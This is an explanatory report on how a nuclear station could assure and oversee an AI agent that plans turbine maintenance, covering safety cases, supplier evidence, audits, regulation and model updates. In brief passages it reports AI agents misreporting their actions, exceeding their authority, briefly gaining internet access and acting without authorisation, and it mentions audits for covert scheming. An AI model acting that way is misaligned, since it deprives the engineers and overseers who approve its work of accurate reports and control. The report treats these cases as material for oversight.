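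It is encouraging that the company's tests found the problem before customers did. But a newer model can be worse at staying within its authority while being better at other things, so an operator cannot assume that an upgrade improves safety. An agent that misreports its actions is a particular problem for a station, because the engineer who approves a schedule may rely on the agent's summary of what has changed.

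Tests before release do not find every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that, during limited use by OpenAI's staff, failed in ways its earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited use. In September, it paused training and some uses of its most capable models after one of them briefly gained internet access. It resumed on 1 October with stronger safeguards, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

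For the maintenance planner, the central claim could be that the agent changes only the draft schedules for its assigned jobs, whatever the language model requests. This is one of the easier claims for the station to support, because its engineers only have to check the ordinary software that carries out the agent's requests. However, the agent can still recommend postponing the wrong inspection without exceeding its authority.

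### Who should do the hazard analysis?

Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024 that AI safety policies were missing much of what engineers do for a critical system. They divide that work into eight steps, starting with a description of the system's surroundings and ending with an assurance case. The developer of a general-purpose model struggles to do the first five, which include hazard analysis and safety requirements, because it doesn't know where customers will use the model. The company that builds a particular application therefore has to do them. The next two steps, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are difficult for anyone when the system learned its behaviour.

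They also found that the company and government policies they examined considered only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The usual remedy was to adjust the model instead of adding a separate guard, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's November description of separate layers of protection partly addresses this criticism, though mostly for its own products.

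The American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The software must still meet general quality standards, as the metal in a component must. Bloomfield and Rushby think most discussion of AI assurance is about this general quality. By this analogy, a system card is closer to a certificate for the metal than to certification of the aircraft.

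*Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that many frontier safety cases start too late. These cases rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour to show that a finished model is safe to release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development. The paper also criticises a published sketch that supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. OpenAI's training guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, since they require a safety case before training continues.

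Developers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose supplier cannot foresee every use. A company whose model drafts letters, writes programs and plans maintenance cannot analyse the hazards of every customer's equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to the people who build applications.

For the maintenance planner, the most useful measurements would probably be how often the model ignores an explicit prohibition, how often its summary leaves out something it did, and how both rates change as a job gets longer. The developer would also need to describe the test conditions, including which tools the model had and whether anything suggested to the model that it was being tested. Engineers at the station could then judge how much of the evidence applies to their planner. For example, if the prohibition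 tests stopped after 50 steps and the planner takes 200, the station would have to test longer jobs itself.

The other reply is that a full account of when a safeguard fails could help an attacker get past it, and that a developer has trade secrets to protect. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to refuse access to an assessor who works under a confidentiality agreement, especially in the nuclear industry, where assessors routinely handle sensitive information. The developer could publish the claim and its limits, and show the assessor the underlying results.

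### Ways to share the evidence

The developer's most economical approach may be to prepare one package of evidence that many customers can use. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (December 2026) argues that reusable evidence can cut costs and duplication for buyers and suppliers. Lu and Bengio also want evidence that other organisations can compare and reuse, because no single organisation sees enough failures and near misses to identify every emerging risk.

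The package could contain the developer's general claims, and each station could add evidence about its own equipment. Stations with the same turbine could also share the work of judging the agent's answers. If an engineer needs an hour to judge the answer to each of the 600 old jobs, one station would need 600 hours, while ten similar stations would need 60 hours each. The combined result would apply to a particular station only if the mix of jobs resembled its own work, and the stations would have to keep the test jobs out of any data the developer might use for training.

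A contract can secure the evidence that the station cannot produce itself. techUK points out that most infrastructure operators buy AI rather than build it, which makes the purchase a natural point to check the supplier's evidence. The station could ask for:

- a named version of the model that stays unchanged for an agreed period, including its instructions and filters
- notice of any change, early enough to repeat the tests
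- prompt reports of serious failures that other customers have had with the same version
- access for the station's assessor to raw results and to the people who produced them
- complete logs that the station owns and stores.

A developer may refuse some of these. One station has little bargaining power with a company that sells to millions of people, although several operators could negotiate together. The developer may also limit its liability to about a year's fees, which could be less than the cost of one unplanned shutdown. Signing such a contract would not reduce the station's own legal responsibility.

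If the evidence falls short, or the supplier refuses to provide it, the station can sensibly give the agent less authority. Drawing on interviews with practitioners, Bosch and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation should match the authority it gives AI to its ability to check, contain, trace and supervise what the AI does. They say too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

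Outside auditors can examine evidence that a developer will not release to every customer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out assessments from inside the company. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining four claims:

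- Training did not encourage the model to work covertly against its developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- The model's reasoning would reveal it.

These could support the trust argument in a station's own case, provided the station uses a model that Apollo assessed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of what it publishes, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A nuclear assessor would probably want to see the removed evidence before relying on the report.

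The market for more ordinary audits is also developing. Professional Security reports that the non-profit body CREST has introduced an accreditation for firms that test the security of systems with language models. An accredited firm has passed an independent check of its methods and skills in security testing, but it may have no expertise in the operator's equipment, such as turbines. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards could make developers' documents easier to compare, but the body would not be independent of the developers that run it.

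techUK includes insurance, procurement, incident reporting and liability in what it calls an accountability infrastructure. Insurers could add financial pressure by refusing cover without complete logs or a fixed version, or by charging less for an agent that only writes drafts. They would have trouble setting prices, though, because there is little claims history for agents.

Shared models make the problem harder. Suppose an insurer covers 100 plants, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about one a year, and ten or more in one year would be extremely rare. But if all the plants use the same model, and a single fault affects all of them once a century on average, the insurer still averages one claim a year, but all 100 arrive together. It would need far more money in reserve and might exclude faults in the shared model,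 leaving operators without cover for the failure that worries them most.

### Duties on critical infrastructure

Regulators may not know which plants share a model. One power station's safety case would not normally show that the grid company and three other stations depend on the same one. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited knowledge of where British infrastructure operators use AI and how dependent they have become on it. RAND Europe is working with AISI on a way to monitor this, with detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors. The concerns include reliance on a few suppliers and failures that spread between connected systems.

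techUK recommends mapping where operators use AI and who is responsible for it. It wants government and regulators to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards, and to add AI to existing incident-reporting schemes instead of creating new ones. It welcomes Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but argues that existing sector regulators should govern AI in infrastructure. techUK represents technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding a new layer of rules.

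Its position also has a good safety argument, because a nuclear regulator understands reactor trips and a general AI regulator probably would not. However, a nuclear regulator mainly has authority over the site licensee. It can stop the station from using an agent, but it may have no power to make a model developer on another continent hand over test results. The station would have to get them through its contract or do without the agent.

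Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in interim advice reported by Professional Security, advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk is acceptable, and then find out what safeguards the model already contains. They should add their own safeguards where the consequences of a failure would exceed the acceptable risk. If the agent communicates with outside systems, other people should be able to tell easily where its activity comes from.

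Some of this advice is hard to organise. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to adding a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. Someone on the night shift would need the authority to stop the maintenance planner without waiting for approval, and would need to know which schedule to use afterwards. The advice is mainly about security, so following it would not show that the planner postpones the right jobs.

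European law will create firmer duties. The EU's AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those used as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. After a postponement, the duties for these components are due to apply from 2 December 2027. The system's legal provider will have to manage risks throughout its life, write technical documentation, make sure it records events, and design it so that people can oversee it. Operators will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent supervisors and keep the logs.

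The maintenance planner may or may not qualify. Its purpose is to save money, but a mistake could endanger people, and the Act's original definition of a safety component takes such consequences into account. If the planner qualifies, a station that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system may itself become the provider and would then need information that only the developer has. To address this, the Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them.

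For critical infrastructure, the Act generally lets the provider check its own compliance, so it does not supply the second, independent assessment that British nuclear regulation expects. The Act does not cover British stations, but their operators could still ask a supplier for the documents it has to write for European customers.

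## How does the evidence stay valid when the agent changes?

The evidence for the maintenance planner describes one version of the agent, doing one job, in a station whose equipment is in a particular condition. Any of these can change after an assessor has accepted the evidence:

- The supplier replaces or adjusts the model.
- Engineers reword the agent's instructions or give it a new tool, such as access to the spare-parts store.
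- Managers give it a new task, such as planning work on the cooling pumps as well as the turbine.
- Sensors wear out, so the agent gets poorer readings than it had in the tests.
- The surroundings drift. An ageing turbine, for example, may develop faults that were rare in the old records.

The first three changes are deliberate, so the station can require a check before each one, provided it is told in time. Sensors wear out without anyone planning it, so the station has to look for wear itself.

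The supplier's changes are the hardest to control. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with language models that a third party can update outside the user's control. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that cloud models may change without notice even though they have version numbers, and recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision. But the identifier is only the supplier's label, so to detect changes it doesn't show, the station could run the same 20 standard jobs every morning. If an update altered the answers to 1 job in 10, the station would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one altered answer on the first day. Engineers would first have to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

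### When the supplier retires the model

Suppose the planner uses a model hosted on the supplier's computers, and the supplier gives six months' notice that it will switch the model off. The station cannot keep the version its assessor accepted, because it never had a copy.

The station now needs a change impact analysis, which works out what a change affects and so what engineers have to recheck. They first list everything that will change, which is usually more than the model. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) includes prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and user interfaces among the parts of a medical product that can change. At the station, engineers will probably reword the planner's instructions to suit the new model, and the new wording could introduce its own faults.

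Next, the engineers trace each change to the claims it affects. They need a record of which evidence supports which claim, but only 8 of the 17 companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed kept links between the product and the case. They can then sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, as Abeywickrama and colleagues propose.

| Claim | Evidence from the old version | Status | What the station does |
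|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes only draft schedules for its assigned jobs | Proof and tests of the software that carries out its requests | Valid, if that software is the same | Check the software version and the format of the new model's requests |
| It wrongly postpones fewer than 1 job in 200 | 600 old jobs without a wrong postponement | Invalid | Repeat the test |
| It hands a job back when records are missing | Trial with blank records | Invalid | Repeat the trial |
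| Its summary lists every change it made | Comparison of summaries with the database log | Invalid | Repeat the comparison |
| Engineers notice bad postponements | Trial with inserted errors | Uncertain | Repeat part of the trial with errors typical of the new model |
| A wrong postponement has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a reactor trip | The station's safety analysis | Uncertain | Check whether the new model postpones the same kinds of job |

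The first claim still holds when the model changes because its proof covers any request the model might make. The 1 in 100 in the last claim is an average, so a model that makes fewer mistakes could still cause more trips if its mistakes involve more important jobs.

Repeating the main test can take less time than the first run. Engineers have already spent an hour on each of the 600 jobs, judging the old model's answers. Where the new model makes the same change to the schedule, the earlier judgement still applies, even if the wording differs. If the two models' schedules differ on 90 jobs, the engineers have 90 hours of work instead of 600. The fault-tolerant control tutorial similarly recommends replaying recorded faults after every update and accepting the update only if a separate validator approves the resulting actions. It also recommends keeping the output format fixed, because an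 update is more likely to break the format than to make the model's reasoning worse.

If the engineers keep adjusting the instructions until a new version passes, a bad version may pass by luck. An agent that wrongly postpones 1 job in 200 on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 600 jobs without a mistake. If the engineers try ten versions that are all this bad, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. They must therefore adjust the agent using other jobs and save the 600 for a single final test.

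The new version could then plan live work alongside the old one for eight weeks, without affecting the schedule. This would cover about 300 jobs and might reveal problems with current records that did not appear in the old jobs.

Before the new version goes into service, an independent assessor should review the new test results and how the engineers sorted the claims, because nobody will retest a claim the engineers wrongly marked as valid. The duty holder then decides whether to use the agent, with the regulator's agreement where the site needs it. If the six months run out first, the station has to plan by hand, so it needs enough people who still know how. It will need them after the switch too, because it cannot go back to the old model if the new one performs poorly.

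Doing the impact analysis before choosing a replacement saves work. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) describes how carmakers often check compliance only after finishing the work. If a learned component then fails, the team may have to collect new data, retrain the component and verify it again.

### Linking claims to live measurements

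An impact analysis starts from a change that someone knows about. A dynamic assurance case also links claims to measurements from the working system, so that engineers find out when a claim may no longer be true. *ACCESS* (2024) demonstrates this on an underwater vehicle. Its case checks the claim about random sensor faults against live sensor readings, whereas a conventional case would rely on a report written before launch. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary experience with using a tool to create and maintain the evidence for an automated parking system.

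Current practice is much less automated. Abeywickrama and colleagues list shortcomings from an earlier literature review:

- Engineers maintain most safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.
- Impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic, so teams may repeat work that is still valid.
- Methods for putting numbers on the effect of a change are limited.
- Tools cover only a narrow range of changes.
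- Links between arguments and evidence are only partly automatic.

Their own work links formal verification to an assurance case for the nuclear inspection robot. One model checker explored all 209 states of the safety controller's design and confirmed that the controller never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same events. A second model checker, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. The team defined 17 properties for PRISM to evaluate, and the tool that regenerates the argument reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves a change to those properties.

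The published model also shows how wear can undermine a result. Each move at full speed uses 20% of the battery, and the robot abandons the mission if it has less than 30% left before a move. Starting from a full battery, it can make the four moves it needs and finish with 20%. If an ageing battery loses 24% on each move, the robot has only 28% left after three moves and never completes a round at full speed. Measuring the battery would reveal this, but running PRISM again with the old figure would not.

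Automatic updates can also preserve a mistake in a formula. Abeywickrama and colleagues say one property guarantees that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower Caution mode. As printed, the formula instead requires every mission to reach a point where the radiation is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode, so it is false for any mission that never meets such radiation. An engineer still has to check that each formula matches the requirement.

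The live part of the system remains a proposal. Monitors would reopen a claim if the robot's surroundings no longer matched an assumption, or if a confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Each claim would also include the estimated cost of replacing its evidence, to help engineers decide what to redo first. The earlier doubts about confidence scores apply here too, and a threshold on something the station can count is easier to defend.

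### A safety performance indicator for the planner

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a specific claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim may no longer hold. For the planner, the claim is that it wrongly postpones at most ten jobs a year. Suppose it postpones about eight jobs a week, most of them correctly.

- Measurement: each week, an engineer picks two postponed jobs at random and judges them without seeing the agent's reasons.
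- Threshold: three wrong postponements in a quarter.
- Required action: the shift manager withdraws the agent's authority to postpone jobs that day, and engineers review every job it has postponed since the last clean quarter. The agent gets its authority back only after the duty holder has approved a correction.

If the agent's error rate is exactly at the limit, this indicator raises an alarm in about 3% of quarters. If the error rate rises to five times the limit, there is about a 65% chance of an alarm in the first quarter. By the end of that quarter, the agent will have wrongly postponed about 13 jobs, with roughly a 1 in 8 chance that at least one causes a reactor trip. Checking all eight jobs each week would take four times the work, but would typically find three mistakes within about three weeks.

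Reactor trips would be a poor indicator because, even at five times the permitted error rate, the agent would cause only one extra trip every two years on average.

### Approving updates in advance

Assessing every update separately can delay improvements, including ones that make a product safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the updates described in the plan without applying again.

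FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a change control plan into three parts, and FDA's August 2025 version keeps them. The first part describes each planned change. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and the device must keep its intended use. Suitable changes might be retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. If an update misses its pass mark or the manufacturer departs from the plan, the change will probably need a new application.

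The lung-disease software Fibresolve has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on data from patients not used in training. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for particular groups of patients. Plans for such updates are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%. In late 2024, Healthcare Dive quoted an official as saying that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

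This kind of plan only partly suits the maintenance planner. Fibresolve's maker retrained its own model and knew what it was changing. The station cannot see what the supplier changed between two general-purpose models, so it cannot describe the change in advance or predict which new faults to test for. A plan that accepted any future model that passed the 600 jobs would rely on the test alone, and the new model might fail in a way the test does not cover.

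The station could reasonably seek advance approval for changes it controls, such as adding a familiar type of pump or correcting a sentence in the instructions. For a new model, the plan could set the tests and pass marks in advance but leave the final decision to the duty holder. A lighter procedure might be enough if the agent only gives advice and engineers still plan every job.

FDA is considering the same problem in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for views and sets no rules. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. The discussion paper also discusses a file about the underlying model for FDA to consult. Applied Clinical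 Trials (2026) notes that submitting this file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety themselves. By November, FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The paper suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests after a change, but it does not say what evidence is needed if a language model judge selected the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out this gap and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of such changes. The maintenance planner needs a similar safeguard. If the station uses a language model to choose the best new instructions, engineers should judge the final test themselves.

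### Incidents, near misses and late warnings

An agent's operating record can support a safety case because it comes from real conditions, but it largely starts again with each new model. If suppliers retire models after a year, the planner never handles more than 2,000 jobs on one version. Even a year with no wrong postponements would show only, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly postpones fewer than about 1 job in 670. That is good enough for this planner, but experience at one station could never show that an agent meets a much stricter target.

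Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, give engineers who record them all far more mistakes to learn from. By the station's figures, there are about 100 wrong postponements for every reactor trip. Engineers should link each report to the claim it casts doubt on. If another station reports that the same model misread an abbreviation in its records, the engineers can check whether their own records use that abbreviation before the planner makes the same mistake. The supplier's duty to pass on such reports therefore needs a deadline.

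The number of reports may fall because staff stop reporting mistakes, even though the agent has not improved. The station can use the weekly check to test for this. Suppose the check finds four wrong postponements in a year, and staff had separately reported only one of them. If staff report a quarter of all wrong postponements, their five reports for the year suggest a total of about 20, twice the permitted number. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are enough to justify investigating.

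Some failures give no useful warning. If the planner scheduled work on both backup pumps at once, the first sign of trouble might be that neither pump started when the reactor needed cooling. An indicator based on past failures would come too late. The station has to block simultaneous work on both pumps in the scheduling software before the agent starts work, and test the block again after any change to the software or the list of pumps.
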